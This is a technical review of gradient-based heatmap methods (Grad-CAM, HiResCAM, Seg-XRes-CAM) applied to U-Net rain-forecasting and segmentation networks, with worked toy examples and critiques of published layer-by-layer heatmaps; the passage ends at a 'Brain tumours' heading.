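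When the target is the sum of all eight pixels, the two methods produce the same picture, because nearly every input pixel has the same gradient, much as in a classifier that averages its feature maps. The only exception is at the right-hand edge, where rain leaves the image. Averaging therefore does the least harm to heatmaps for whole-image totals, but these show movement poorly. Single places are otherwise better targets, but averaging harms their heatmaps the most. The Dutch rain heatmaps probably suffer less from averaging than a heatmap for one town would, because their targets include all the rainy pixels.

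The gradients of a real network will vary from place to place, even for a total. In *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities*, for example, the formula takes the mean in millimetres, not logarithms, so wet cells carry more weight than dry ones. The gradients in the last ConvLSTM layer should therefore tend to be larger around wet cells, but the study averages them into one weight per feature map.

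Elementwise weighting can miss the reason for a dry forecast, as the row for output pixel 5 shows. The forecast there is dry because input pixel 4 is dry, and rain at pixel 4 would raise it millimetre for millimetre. But the feature value at pixel 4 is zero, so multiplying it by the gradient gives zero and the heatmap is blank. Elementwise weighting measures each contribution relative to a feature value of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this kind of reference point among the choices that determine what an explanation means, and they recommend reporting it. A trained network might represent dry air by a nonzero value in some feature map, so the dry pixel could appear in the heatmap, but this is not guaranteed.

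### Two versions for segmentation

*Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) adapted elementwise weighting to segmentation and made the amount of averaging adjustable. The method divides each map of gradients into windows and replaces the values in each window with their mean or maximum. It then enlarges the result to the map's original size and multiplies it by the feature map. The method is the same as HiResCAM when the window is 1 × 1, and the same as Grad-CAM when it takes the mean over a window as large as the map.

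On the strip, with output pixel 3 as the target, averaging the gradients over windows of 1, 2 and 4 pixels gives 4, 2 and 1 at pixel 2, and 0 at pixel 6 in each case. Pixel 6 lights up only when the window covers all eight pixels. Location is still lost within a window, so with a window of 4, a shower at pixel 4 would light up even though it had no influence. In a rain network, this could matter even for small windows, because a 2 × 2 window on the Dutch bottleneck grid covers 32 km in each direction, about as far as rain typically moves in the half hour being forecast.

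Hasany and colleagues tried the method on three networks, one trained on everyday photographs and two on abdominal CT scans, always using the bottleneck layer. They compared the results with RISE, a method that needs no gradients. RISE masks random parts of the input and records how well the network still segments the chosen region. They measured this with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by their combined size, so 1 means a perfect match. Each RISE heatmap is the sum of 2,000 masks, with every mask weighted by its score.

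The Seg-XRes-CAM paper shows four examples: a point on a car, a bird, and regions of a stomach and a liver. The Seg-Grad-CAM heatmaps showed little relation to the region they were meant to explain, while those from Seg-XRes-CAM were more localised and looked more like the RISE heatmaps. Because RISE works by changing the input, this agreement is better evidence than a heatmap that looks sensible, but the researchers judged it only by eye.

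They also checked whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the network to segment the region. For one woman in a group and one bird, they kept only the parts of the image where the heatmap exceeded 0.2, ran the network again and calculated the Dice score. Taking the maximum in each window kept more of the image than taking the mean, and gave a higher Dice score. With the mean, the bird's segmentation sometimes failed completely. It is hard to conclude much from this, since keeping more of an image should generally make it easier to segment. Hasany and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps tend to be too fine to be sufficient, and suggest widening the bright areas afterwards, which would bring back some of the places that elementwise weighting had excluded.

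Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, independently proposed Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, which is the same calculation without the windows. They trained U-Nets on street scenes, panoramic dental X-rays and kidney scans. For the cars in a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the road, while Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM highlighted only pixels related to the cars. The differences were larger in the medical images. For an upper wisdom tooth, a kidney and a tumour, the Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM heatmaps marked the area around the target, while the researchers could make little sense of the Seg-Grad-CAM ones.

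Rheude and colleagues report that some segmentations remained unexplained. The method also fails on small images, because their deepest feature maps have too few cells to show detail. The researchers relied on visual comparison and left quantitative tests to future work.

In both studies, a heatmap counts as a success if it stays close to its target. Elementwise weighting partly ensures this, because it can never highlight a cell that has no influence on the target. Within the area of influence, closeness is weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate. A network might well use the road to recognise a car, and a heatmap confined to the car would then omit the road. The evidence for rain often lies upwind, so the criterion could be badly misleading there.

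### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires everything after the chosen layer to be linear. In a U-Net that forecasts rain, the last decoder layer meets this condition because only the final 1 × 1 convolution comes after it. But that convolution processes each pixel separately, so the elementwise heatmap for one output pixel marks only that same pixel. The heatmap is exact, but it can't show which part of the radar image the forecast came from.

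For that, we need an earlier layer, such as the bottleneck, which has many nonlinear steps after it. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee in such cases. Multiplying a feature value by its gradient gives the feature's contribution only if the gradient stays constant while the value falls to zero.

Suppose two features both have the value 4, and the later layers add them but cap the forecast at 5 mm. A network can do this with a ReLU by computing 5 − ReLU(5 − x), where x is the sum. Here x is 8, so the forecast is 5 mm and a slight change in either feature has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank whether or not they are averaged. Yet removing both features would reduce the forecast to zero.

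Max pooling, which follows the earlier encoder layers, causes a different error. If neighbouring cells hold 4 and 3, pooling keeps only the 4, so elementwise weighting assigns 4 to the first cell and 0 to the second. But removing the first cell would lower the pooled value by only 1, because the pooled value would then be 3.

The values can still add up correctly. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) explains that in ReLU networks, the score equals the sum of the elementwise products at a layer plus the contributions of the biases in later layers. In the capped forecast, the two features contribute 0 and the bias of 5 contributes all 5 mm, so the heatmap omits the rain that produced the total.

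In a U-Net, the bottleneck accounts for even less of the score, because the skip connections carry information around it. The forecast is then the sum of three parts: the elementwise values at the bottleneck, the corresponding values for the features that arrive through the skip connections, and the biases. A bottleneck heatmap shows only the first part. Comparing the sum of its values before the ReLU with the target score would roughly show how much is missing, but neither segmentation paper reports this check. The three-part sum also no longer holds for networks with attention modules, such as SmaAt-UNet, because these modules multiply features by weights computed from those same features.

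In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) criticise the Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM papers for relying on visual comparison, and test both kinds of weighting on pretrained segmentation networks. In one test, they started from a blank image, restored the pixels in the target region that a heatmap ranked highest, and measured how much the network's confidence rose. Averaged gradients did better than elementwise ones, with a gain of 0.281 against 0.226 on one collection of photographs and 0.123 against 0.060 on another. The first difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 for both methods. Sakib and colleagues note that this test tends to favour broad heatmaps, so the result does not refute the algebra. However, it is no evidence that the elementwise heatmaps were better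 at picking out pixels sufficient for the prediction.

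## What a heatmap from each layer can and cannot show

With either kind of weighting, we still have to choose which layer to compute the heatmap from. In a forecasting U-Net, this choice largely determines whether the heatmap lies over the rain in the input, the rain in the forecast, or somewhere in between.

### The last decoder layer returns the forecast

The U-Net counterpart of a classifier's last convolutional layer is the last set of decoder feature maps, which feed the final 1 × 1 convolution. The forecast at each pixel is then

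ŷ(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j) + b

with the same weights wₖ and bias b at every pixel. Let the target score y be the sum of ŷ over a region M. Raising Aₖ(i,j) slightly raises y at the rate wₖ if the pixel lies inside M, and has no effect if it lies outside. So |M| of the N positions have the gradient wₖ, the rest have zero, and the average is

αₖ = |M| wₖ / N

Using these averages as the weights in Grad-CAM gives

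heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ ) = (|M|/N) · ReLU(ŷ − b)

This is the forecast minus one constant, multiplied by another. The target region affects only the factor |M|/N, which disappears when we rescale the heatmap for display. A heatmap for one town therefore looks the same as one for the whole country.

The result follows from the definitions alone, so it holds regardless of how well the network was trained. It requires a linear last layer that treats each pixel separately, and a score that adds up raw values (millimetres of rain, or logits in segmentation) from one output map. The networks of Renault and Mehrkanoon and of Stavrou and Mehrkanoon both end in a 1 × 1 convolution that produces a single map. So at this layer, it doesn't matter whether Renault and Mehrkanoon summed over the whole map or only over the rainy pixels.

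More elaborate scores don't help either. If a score changes at the rate g(i,j) when the forecast at pixel (i,j) rises, the gradient for map k is g(i,j)·wₖ, and its average over pixels is wₖ times the mean of g. The heatmap is again the forecast if that mean is positive, and blank if it is zero. If the mean is negative, the heatmap is the forecast inverted, brightest where the network predicts the least rain. The score "third pixel minus second", the best of the four earlier scores at detecting movement, has rates of +1 and −1, so its heatmap is blank here.

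When a network has several output maps, the heatmap can combine them. If the score sums the forecasts for twelve lead times, the heatmap is a weighted sum of those forecasts. If the score uses softmax probabilities, the heatmap mixes the logit maps of different classes.

In a classifier, the same algebra produces the class activation map, which shows the locations that are otherwise lost in the averaging. A forecasting network outputs the map itself without averaging it, so the heatmap gives the user no new information.

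The problem shows up in the strip of eight pixels, where the network moves a 4 mm shower from pixel 2 to pixel 3 and a 2 mm shower from pixel 6 to pixel 7. Suppose the last layer holds one feature map equal to the forecast, with a weight of 1 and no bias.

| Target | Grad-CAM at pixels 3 and 7 | Elementwise at pixels 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Output pixel 3 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 4 and 0 |
| Output pixel 7 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 and 2 |
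| Output pixel 5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Sum of all eight | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |

Grad-CAM highlights pixels 3 and 7 for every target. The heatmap is usually laid over the input, where it highlights two places where no rain has fallen but not the two showers that produced the forecast. A network that ignored the radar and returned the same forecast from memory would get the same heatmap.

With elementwise weighting, the heatmap does reflect the target region M. The gradient is wₖ inside M and zero outside, so the heatmap before the ReLU is the forecast minus its bias, ŷ − b, cropped to M. It contains no more information about the input than the Grad-CAM heatmap. If M consists of all the rainy pixels, cropping removes only areas that were already nearly dark, so the two heatmaps look much alike.

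Published observations fit the derivation. Vinogradova and colleagues found that heatmaps became more like the logits towards the end of the decoder. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) found the final decoder layers uninformative in a U-Net that locates crack tips in metal. They attribute this to sparse features with little variation, but their target is the average logit over the whole output, so a linear last layer would be enough to explain the result.

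### Paths around the bottleneck

The bottleneck avoids this problem because many convolutions separate it from the output. But it receives only part of what the decoder uses. Williams, Falck and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for U-Net Design and Analysis*, define a U-Net recursively, which makes the structure clear. In simplified notation, the result at level i is

uᵢ = Dᵢ(uᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

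Here eᵢ stands for the encoder's features at that resolution, uᵢ₋₁ for the result from the next coarser level, and Dᵢ for the decoder step that combines them. The features eᵢ reach this step directly through the skip connection and indirectly through the coarser level, which starts from a pooled copy of them. A gradient at the bottleneck accounts only for the indirect route. It measures how the score would change if a bottleneck value rose while all the skip features stayed the same, although a real change in the rain would alter both.

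Suppose the decoder adds what it receives through the bottleneck and through a skip connection. The forecast for Town A is 5 mm of rain, with 1 mm coming through the bottleneck and 4 mm through the skip connection. The forecast for Town B is 2 mm, all through the bottleneck. If the target is the total for both towns, the elementwise values at the bottleneck are 1 for A and 2 for B. The heatmap is therefore twice as bright over B, even though A has more than twice as much rain in the forecast. Standard practice, as Draelos and Carin describe it, is then to rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which removes any sign that most of A's rain is missing from the heatmap.

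Talies and colleagues suspect that something like this affects their own heatmaps. They compared several variants of class activation mapping on one crack-tip network and found that the results differed much more than researchers had reported for classifiers. The choice of layer and score also changed the heatmaps. They suggest that skip connections spread information in ways that some methods do not capture, but they did not test this.

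Any path from an input pixel to an output pixel crosses from encoder to decoder exactly once, through the bottleneck or one of the skip connections. The distance rain moves limits which of these routes the network can use to forecast it. The table gives the farthest distance over which rain can influence the forecast through each route, assuming a 288 × 288 radar map with 1 km pixels and the original U-Net's two 3 × 3 convolutions per level. Attention modules can extend these distances.

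| Route | Grid | Cell width | Farthest influence, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top skip connection | 288 × 288 | 1 km | 4 km |
| Second skip connection | 144 × 144 | 2 km | 13 km |
| Third skip connection | 72 × 72 | 4 km | 30 km |
| Fourth skip connection | 36 × 36 | 8 km | 64 km |
| Bottleneck | 18 × 18 | 16 km | 100 km |

If rain travels 30 km in half an hour, the top two skip connections cannot carry information about it to its forecast position. The bottleneck and the fourth skip connection can, and the third barely can. Because this information can bypass the bottleneck, a bottleneck heatmap might miss even the rain that moves, as well as fine detail near the edges of showers.

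How much a layer's heatmap misses depends on what the network learned. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that skip connections substantially improve the segmentation of small, tightly packed shapes. In *Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections* (2023), a U-Net without skip connections did worse at outlining skin lesions but stayed competitive on images of colon tissue and on abdominal scans. On the abdominal scans, a version with one skip connection did best. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the decoder's information about the output reached its maximum before the point where the top skip connection joins, so that connection no longer added anything useful.

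These are all segmentation networks, whose output lies directly over the input, and a rain network may well split the computation differently among its layers. We therefore cannot tell from a network's diagram how incomplete its bottleneck heatmap is. The question does not arise for networks without skip connections, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* points out that the segmentation network DeepLabV3 is one of these.

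Heatmaps can also be computed from encoder layers. An encoder level's output usually feeds both its own skip connection and all deeper levels, so its gradient covers both routes. Only skip connections from shallower levels bypass it, so none bypass the first level. However, the first level's features are simple, and a long chain of nonlinear steps lies between them and the forecast. Talies and colleagues average heatmaps from several blocks, which covers more routes but counts the deep ones repeatedly, since each encoder level's gradient already includes the deeper levels.

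Even within one level, a heatmap depends on which module it is taken from. According to Renault and Mehrkanoon, the output of an attention module in SmaAt-UNet goes only into the skip connection, whereas in their own network it also continues down the encoder. A heatmap from that module would therefore include the deeper route only in their network.

### What fits in a 16 km cell

The network halves the image's width and height four times, from 288 pixels to 18, so the bottleneck heatmap for the whole Dutch radar image has only 324 values. Each cell is 16 km wide. A shower 5 km wide would fill about a tenth of a cell's area, and rain typically moves a third of a cell's width in the five minutes between radar images. A 5 km shift in an interpolated contour would therefore be meaningless, even if the contour seems to follow the edge of a rain band.

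A cell also summarises a much larger area of the image than it covers on the enlarged heatmap. In the original U-Net design, a bottleneck cell has a receptive field 140 pixels wide, but the enlarged heatmap assigns its value to a square 16 pixels wide, or 1.3% of the field's area. Pixels near the centre of the field have the most influence, so the mismatch should be smaller in practice. Still, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a class activation map may be "localizing more than it should" because of this mismatch. It adds that the heatmap can miss the responsible pixel completely in constructed cases, which it describes as artificial.

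*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes enlarging heatmaps by spreading each cell's value over its receptive field in a bell curve, instead of using ordinary interpolation. This shows the uncertainty more accurately. An 18 × 18 rain heatmap enlarged this way would probably show a few broad blobs.

### Which past frame mattered

A forecaster would want to know whether the network compared several radar images to estimate the rain's motion or only blurred the latest one. Grad-CAM cannot show this for the Dutch networks, because they stack the past images as input channels.

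A filter in the first convolution has separate weights for each frame. It applies them and adds the results into a single feature map:

A(i,j) = Σₜ (Kₜ ∗ Xₜ)(i,j)

where Xₜ is the frame at time t, Kₜ the filter's weights for that frame, and ∗ stands for convolution. The sum has no time index. Networks of the SmaAt-UNet family use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, so they still combine the frames within the first layer.

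We can see the effect by giving the strip an earlier frame, in which the two showers were at pixels 1 and 5. One network computes a feature by doubling the latest frame. Another shifts the earlier frame right by one pixel and adds it to the latest frame. Both get 8 at pixel 2 and 4 at pixel 6. If their later layers are identical, their forecasts and all their heatmaps from this feature onwards are identical too. But only the second network responds to movement. If the larger shower had stayed at pixel 2 in both frames, the second network would have produced 4 at each of pixels 2 and 3, while the first would still have produced 8 at pixel 2.

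*A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (2017) states that the first layer of such networks collapses all the information about time, so later layers cannot reason about it. *Tools for Extracting Spatio-Temporal Patterns in Meteorological Image Sequences* (2022) says that this layer has to find every pattern that spans several time steps. Both claims are slightly too strong, since a filter could give weight to a single frame and pass it on unmixed. But training doesn't require filters to keep frames separate, and even if they did, Grad-CAM would combine the frames when it adds all the feature maps together.

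The loss also affects how we display a heatmap. Rain moving at 1 km per minute travels 55 km between the first and last of twelve frames, more than the width of three bottleneck cells. The same bright cells may therefore lie over a shower in the last frame and over dry land in the first, and we cannot tell from the heatmap which frame to use as the background.

Other architectures keep the time dimension through more layers. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) uses filters that slide through time as well as space, so each layer returns a sequence of feature maps. ConvLSTM layers, which process the frames one after another, can also return a sequence. A heatmap from these layers could have a time axis, but we would have to read it cautiously. After a few layers, each time slice also contains information from neighbouring frames, and a ConvLSTM's last slice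 can contain information from the whole sequence.

For networks that stack frames, the simplest remedy is to apply elementwise weighting at the input and keep the channels separate, which gives one heatmap per radar image. Draelos and Carin point out that this is the same as gradient times input, an older method whose heatmaps tend to be noisy.

### A feature need not sit where its cause sits

Laying an enlarged heatmap over the input assumes that whatever activated a feature lies at the same place in the image. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that the step has no theoretical justification, although it usually works for classifiers. It attributes this to translational equivariance, which means that if an object moves ten pixels to the right in the input, so do the features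 it activates.

A network can be equivariant and still forecast a feature in a different place from its cause. The strip network is equivariant except at the edges, since moving a shower one pixel right in the input moves its forecast one pixel right too. But every forecast feature is one pixel to the right of the rain that caused it, and equivariance only keeps that gap constant.

Convolutions can easily create such gaps. A 3 × 3 filter with a 1 in the middle of its left column and zeros elsewhere copies each value from the cell on its left, which moves the pattern one cell to the right. Two of these filters at the bottleneck would move rain 32 km, about as far as it typically travels in half an hour. A trained network has the necessary parts, though it would need something more flexible because rain doesn't always move east.

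Training also encourages the gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that segmentation networks learn from a correct label at every pixel, which pushes each feature to describe the part of the image around it. A forecasting network also learns from a correct value at every pixel, but that value is the rain half an hour later, so its final features have to match where the rain will be, even if its early features still match where the rain is now.

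The network moves the rain somewhere between these layers, but the architecture doesn't determine which layers do this. In the original U-Net design, the convolutions up to and including the bottleneck can carry information roughly 70 km, and those after it roughly 30 km. Either group could make a 30 km shift alone, or they could share it. A bright bottleneck cell might therefore mark the rain's present position, its forecast position, or a point between them. Spreading the cell's value in a bell curve wouldn't solve this, because the curve would extend equally far upwind and downwind of the cell.

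We also can't correct the heatmap by shifting it back along the wind unless we know how much of the movement the network has completed by that layer. *Do Echo Top Heights Improve Deep Learning Nowcasts?* (2025) describes older forecasting methods that avoid this problem. They estimate a motion field from recent radar images and carry the rain along it, so a user can trace any forecast pixel back to its source. But they assume the rain changes only slowly as it moves, which is often wrong for thunderstorms.

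The gap grows with lead time. Renault and Mehrkanoon also trained networks to forecast three hours ahead, in which time rain moving at 1 km per minute travels 180 km, or eleven of the eighteen bottleneck cells. *RainAI* (2023) gives its network 516 km of surroundings in each direction for eight-hour forecasts. At such distances, a heatmap from the last decoder layer could lie over a different country from the rain that produced the forecast.

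## Heatmaps read layer by layer in trained networks

A U-Net's architecture limits what each layer can do, but training determines what each one does within those limits. In at least seven studies between 2020 and 2026, researchers tried to see what the layers do by computing heatmaps at several levels of a trained network and describing them. The studies covered street scenes, rain radar, simulated physics and brain scans.

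### Street scenes

Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of city traffic. Heatmaps from the network's first layers had edge-like structures, which the researchers treated as a sanity check because early filters typically respond to edges. However, Grad-CAM multiplies an edge filter's whole feature map by one weight, so the heatmap would show edges all over the image even if the later layers used them in only one corner.

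They preferred the bottleneck to late decoder layers based on a visual impression, which readers can't check because both published heatmaps come from the bottleneck. They also compared the bottleneck only with the end of the decoder, so it may not be the best layer overall.

The heatmap for the class "sky" may have highlighted the tree because the network used it as a cue for the sky around it. But the target summed the sky logit over the whole image, including the tree's own pixels, so features on the tree may have raised the logit only there, for instance where sky shows between the branches. Summing over open sky alone would be a fairer test of the first explanation.

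### Four rain networks from one research group

The next four studies share an author, Siamak Mehrkanoon, and their networks are all based on SmaAt-UNet and were trained on Dutch radar data. These similarities could make their heatmaps look alike.

Renault and Mehrkanoon built SAR-UNet by adding a shortcut to every block of convolutions. They computed separate heatmaps for the convolutions and the shortcut in each block, and for the attention modules in the encoder, about 30 in total for one forecast. At the first encoder level, only the areas with the heaviest rain in the latest radar image were bright. By the third level, the bright area had grown to match the whole area of rain. The heatmaps for the two deepest encoder levels and the first decoder level showed a few bright dots on a dark background.

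In the last three decoder levels, the heatmaps resembled the forecast. Renault and Mehrkanoon suggest that these layers smooth the forecast and make it look more realistic. But a Grad-CAM heatmap taken just before the output has to resemble the forecast, whatever the layers before it do.

It is also unclear which forecast the heatmaps explain. The study trained networks for 15 combinations of input length and lead time, and the example case includes forecasts for 30 to 180 minutes ahead. Rain typically moves six times as far in 180 minutes as in 30, so a bright area in a heatmap could be in the right place for one forecast but not for another.

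Renault and Mehrkanoon also compare the two paths through each block. In the encoder, the block's heatmap looked more like that of the convolutions, and in the decoder more like that of the shortcut. They infer that the paths gradually switch roles. Some algebra makes this comparison exact. The block's output S is the sum of the convolutions' output D and the shortcut's output R. A small increase in D changes the forecast exactly as much as the same increase in R, so the gradients for D, R and S are identical, and so are the Grad-CAM weights. Before the ReLU, therefore,

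heatmap(S) = heatmap(D) + heatmap(R)

We can read each path's share from the heatmaps only if they use the same colour scale. Suppose D gives 6 and 2 at two positions, and R gives 0.3 and 0.9, so that R contributes about an eighth of the total. If we divide each heatmap by its own maximum, D becomes 1 and 0.33, and R becomes 0.33 and 1, so the two paths look equally important. The paper doesn't state how it scaled the heatmaps, so it is also unclear why the attention modules' heatmaps have fewer red areas than the blocks' heatmaps. This would mean lower values if the scale is shared, but only a steeper fall from the peak if each heatmap has its own scale.

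Renault and Mehrkanoon also computed heatmaps for a version of SAR-UNet that predicts cloud cover over France. Each pixel in its images is either cloud or clear sky. The heatmap for an early encoder level was bright along the borders of the clouds, and the one for the deepest encoder level was bright along the same borders in wider patches. In the decoder, the bright areas moved to the centres of the clouds and then covered almost all of them.

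The borders in the early layers' heatmaps partly follow from the data. Deep inside a cloud, a small filter receives the same input everywhere and gives the same response, so its output can vary only near a border. The heatmap at the deepest encoder level followed the clouds here but showed scattered dots for rain, so this architecture does not always produce the dots.

The GA-SmaAt-GNet of Reulen and Mehrkanoon has two encoders and one decoder. One encoder takes twelve rain maps covering an hour. The other takes 25 masks, computed from those maps, that mark where the hour's total exceeded 1 mm, 2 mm and so on up to 25 mm. In the heavy-rain case they show, the heatmaps for the first two levels of the rain-map encoder were bright where heavy rain fell in the *following* hour. The heatmap for the first level of the mask encoder was bright where heavy rain had already fallen. From the third level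 down, neither encoder's heatmaps had a clear connection to heavy rain.

The match with the following hour is odd because the convolutions at the first level can carry information across only about 2 pixels, or 5 km, whereas rain typically moves 60 km in an hour. The network may have picked out existing rain that was going to persist, or the rain in the two hours may just have overlapped, and one example isn't enough to determine which.

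The two encoders' heatmaps highlight different places, and Reulen and Mehrkanoon conclude from this that the encoders contribute to distinct areas of the prediction. The heatmaps cannot show this, because they are all computed for a single score that covers all the rainy pixels together. Showing which part of the forecast each encoder affected would require a separate target score for each part.

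Two other details make these heatmaps hard to interpret. The maps are only 64 pixels wide, so the deepest level has 4 × 4 cells, each 38 km across, and a heatmap that coarse may well look "abstract". Each forecast is also the average of ten runs with dropout, which randomly switches off features at two points in the decoder. The paper doesn't say whether dropout was on for Grad-CAM. If it was, a second run would have given a different heatmap.

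*SSA-UNet* (Turzi and Mehrkanoon, 2025) reduces the size of SmaAt-UNet by making some convolutions process channels in separate groups, then shuffling the channels between groups. At the first level, the modified block's heatmap resembled the input rain. At the third, it began to favour regions with little or no rain, and at the fifth, all the heatmaps were scattered over marginal areas. Turzi and Mehrkanoon suggest that deeper layers capture more abstract features. They describe the target only as the "class score", although the network has no classes. The example case includes forecasts up to 60 minutes ahead, which only the version that outputs twelve maps produces, so the score may combine several lead times.

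Stavrou and Mehrkanoon report nearly the opposite for SmaAT-QMix-UNet, whose deeper layers combine 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters. The heatmaps for the first three levels outlined the main rain areas, and those for the convolutions in the two deepest levels stayed focused on rain. In the decoder, the bright areas began on intense rain, spread out, and then contracted onto the heaviest rain. They conclude that the mixed filters preserve location.

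| Study | First encoder levels | Deepest encoder levels | End of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and Mehrkanoon | Heaviest rain, then all rain | A few scattered dots | Close to the forecast |
| Reulen and Mehrkanoon | Heavy rain, past or future | No clear link to heavy rain | Close to the forecast |
| Turzi and Mehrkanoon | The input rain | Little or no rain, then scattered margins | Less scattered than deeper levels |
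| Stavrou and Mehrkanoon | Main rain areas | Main rain structures | Heaviest rain |

The accounts agree most about the layers at the two ends of the network, where the architecture largely determines what the heatmaps look like. They conflict about the deepest layers, where we might learn something from a heatmap that we couldn't work out from the network's diagram.

These differences may come from the networks themselves, but the studies also used different example cases and numbers of output maps, and perhaps different target scores. The code for all four studies is public, so someone could compare the networks much more fairly by running them on the same radar images with the same target.

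When a heatmap highlights dry land, a deep feature may already be marking where rain will fall, or averaging the gradients may have produced a false highlight. The heatmap would look the same in either case.

It is also unclear which result would have counted against any of these networks. Turzi and Mehrkanoon connect highlights on dry areas with the abstract features expected of deep layers, while Stavrou and Mehrkanoon take highlights on rain as a sign that deep layers retain information about location. If either pattern can indicate that a network works as intended, seeing one of them is only weak evidence that the network does.

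### The codeword bottleneck

Vector quantisation also complicates SmaAT-QMix-UNet's deepest encoder heatmaps. The encoder ends in an 18 × 18 grid, with a vector of 512 numbers in each cell. Before the decoder receives this grid, the network replaces each vector with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, called codewords, and this replacement has no useful gradient.

Suppose each cell holds one number instead of 512, the only codewords are 1 and 3, and the decoder doubles its input. The network rounds an encoder value of 2.6 to the nearest codeword, 3, and the decoder forecasts 6 mm. A value of 2.7 also rounds to 3, so the forecast doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The forecast changes only when the encoder value crosses 2, where it jumps between 2 mm and 6 mm.

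The deepest encoder level reaches the decoder only through the codewords, so its heatmap would be blank if computed with the true gradient. Shallower levels also have skip connections that bypass the codewords, so their heatmaps would not be blank, but they would omit everything that passes through the bottleneck.

The same problem arises in training, where Stavrou and Mehrkanoon use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. On the backward pass, it skips the replacement and copies the codeword's gradient to the encoder vector. In the example, this substitute gradient is 2.

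The paper states that training uses the substitute gradient, but not whether Grad-CAM does. It probably does, since the paper describes bright areas at the deepest level, which the true gradient could not produce. The answer depends on how the programmer wrote the vector quantisation step, so the code on GitHub should settle it. For example, SpeechBrain, a software library for speech processing, has one version of this step that returns an error if a program tries to compute its gradient, and points users to a separate straight-through version.

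The substitute gradient shows how the forecast would change if the codeword moved slightly. In the trained network, codewords are fixed, and a cell can only switch between them. If the encoder value falls from 2.01 to 1.99, the cell switches from 3 to 1 and the forecast drops by 4 mm. The substitute gradient predicts a drop of only 0.04 mm.

We could avoid the substitute by computing the heatmap just after the replacement, because every step from there to the forecast has an ordinary gradient. But Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole grid, so any two cells with the same codeword would get the same value. The 324 cells would have at most 32 different values, so the heatmap would just be a map of the codewords in different colours.

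Training also pulls the encoder vectors towards their codewords, so a heatmap taken just before the replacement probably looks similar. This may partly explain why SmaAT-QMix-UNet's deepest heatmaps follow the rain. If some codewords stand for rain, the heatmaps could highlight them wherever it is raining.

To interpret such a heatmap, we would need to know what each codeword stands for. Stavrou and Mehrkanoon plot the codewords with UMAP, a technique for arranging high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They suggest inspecting the clusters alongside the heatmaps, but their figures show the two separately.

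The small number of codewords also makes a direct check possible. We could replace the codeword in one cell with each of the other 31, rerun the network, and record how the forecast changes. Doing this for every cell would take 10,044 runs, or less than seven minutes for one forecast at the reported inference time of 39 milliseconds.

### Simulated physics

Simulations are better than radar for judging heatmaps, because we know from the equations how everything moves. In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) trained U-Nets to imitate simulations of processes such as diffusion, turbulent flow and chemical reactions. Each network takes seven consecutive states of a 64 × 64 grid and predicts the change to the next state.

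They call their method Grad-CAM, but it uses elementwise weighting, as HiResCAM does, and then averages over the channels. They also appear to use a different target, since they describe the heatmaps as showing which regions contribute most to the loss, the error that training minimises. They made new heatmaps every 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and each heatmap combines examples from all stages of the simulations.

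In many of the datasets, the heatmaps for the deep blocks faded as training went on. For diffusion, the heatmaps for the blocks with the coarsest grid went dark at epoch 200, the next at 280 and the next at 360. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it shrinks as the forecasts improve. If the forecasts were perfect, every block would have a blank heatmap, including the blocks the network relied on most, so a dark heatmap doesn't show that the network has stopped using a block.

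The published errors fit this explanation fairly well, although they come from held-out simulations rather than the training data. Two of the ten blocks stayed active on a dataset with an error of 0.0004, while all ten did on turbulent flow, where the error was 0.143. One of the chemical datasets is an exception, with only four active blocks despite an error of 0.136.

Heatmaps for encoder and decoder blocks of the same resolution usually faded at the same time. This, too, should follow largely from the architecture, because every route from an encoder block to the output passes through the decoder block of the same resolution. If the gradient vanishes in the decoder block, it must also vanish in the encoder block.

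Nguyen and Sandfeld also interpret the shapes in the heatmaps as signatures of transport. Where everything moved horizontally, they saw vertical streaks in two middle decoder blocks. In most other datasets, where things moved both horizontally and vertically, they saw crosses. They predict, but don't show, that vertical motion would produce horizontal streaks. Rotating the simulations by 90 degrees and retraining the network would test this. The crosses appear in the same two blocks for diffusion, turbulence and a chemical reaction, so they could also be a product of the coarse grids in those blocks.

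Nguyen and Sandfeld's explanation of why the crosses fade for diffusion is less convincing. They connect the fading with diffusion slowing down over the course of a simulation. But the heatmaps show changes over the course of training, and they point out that early epochs do not correspond to early stages of the simulation.

### Brain tumours

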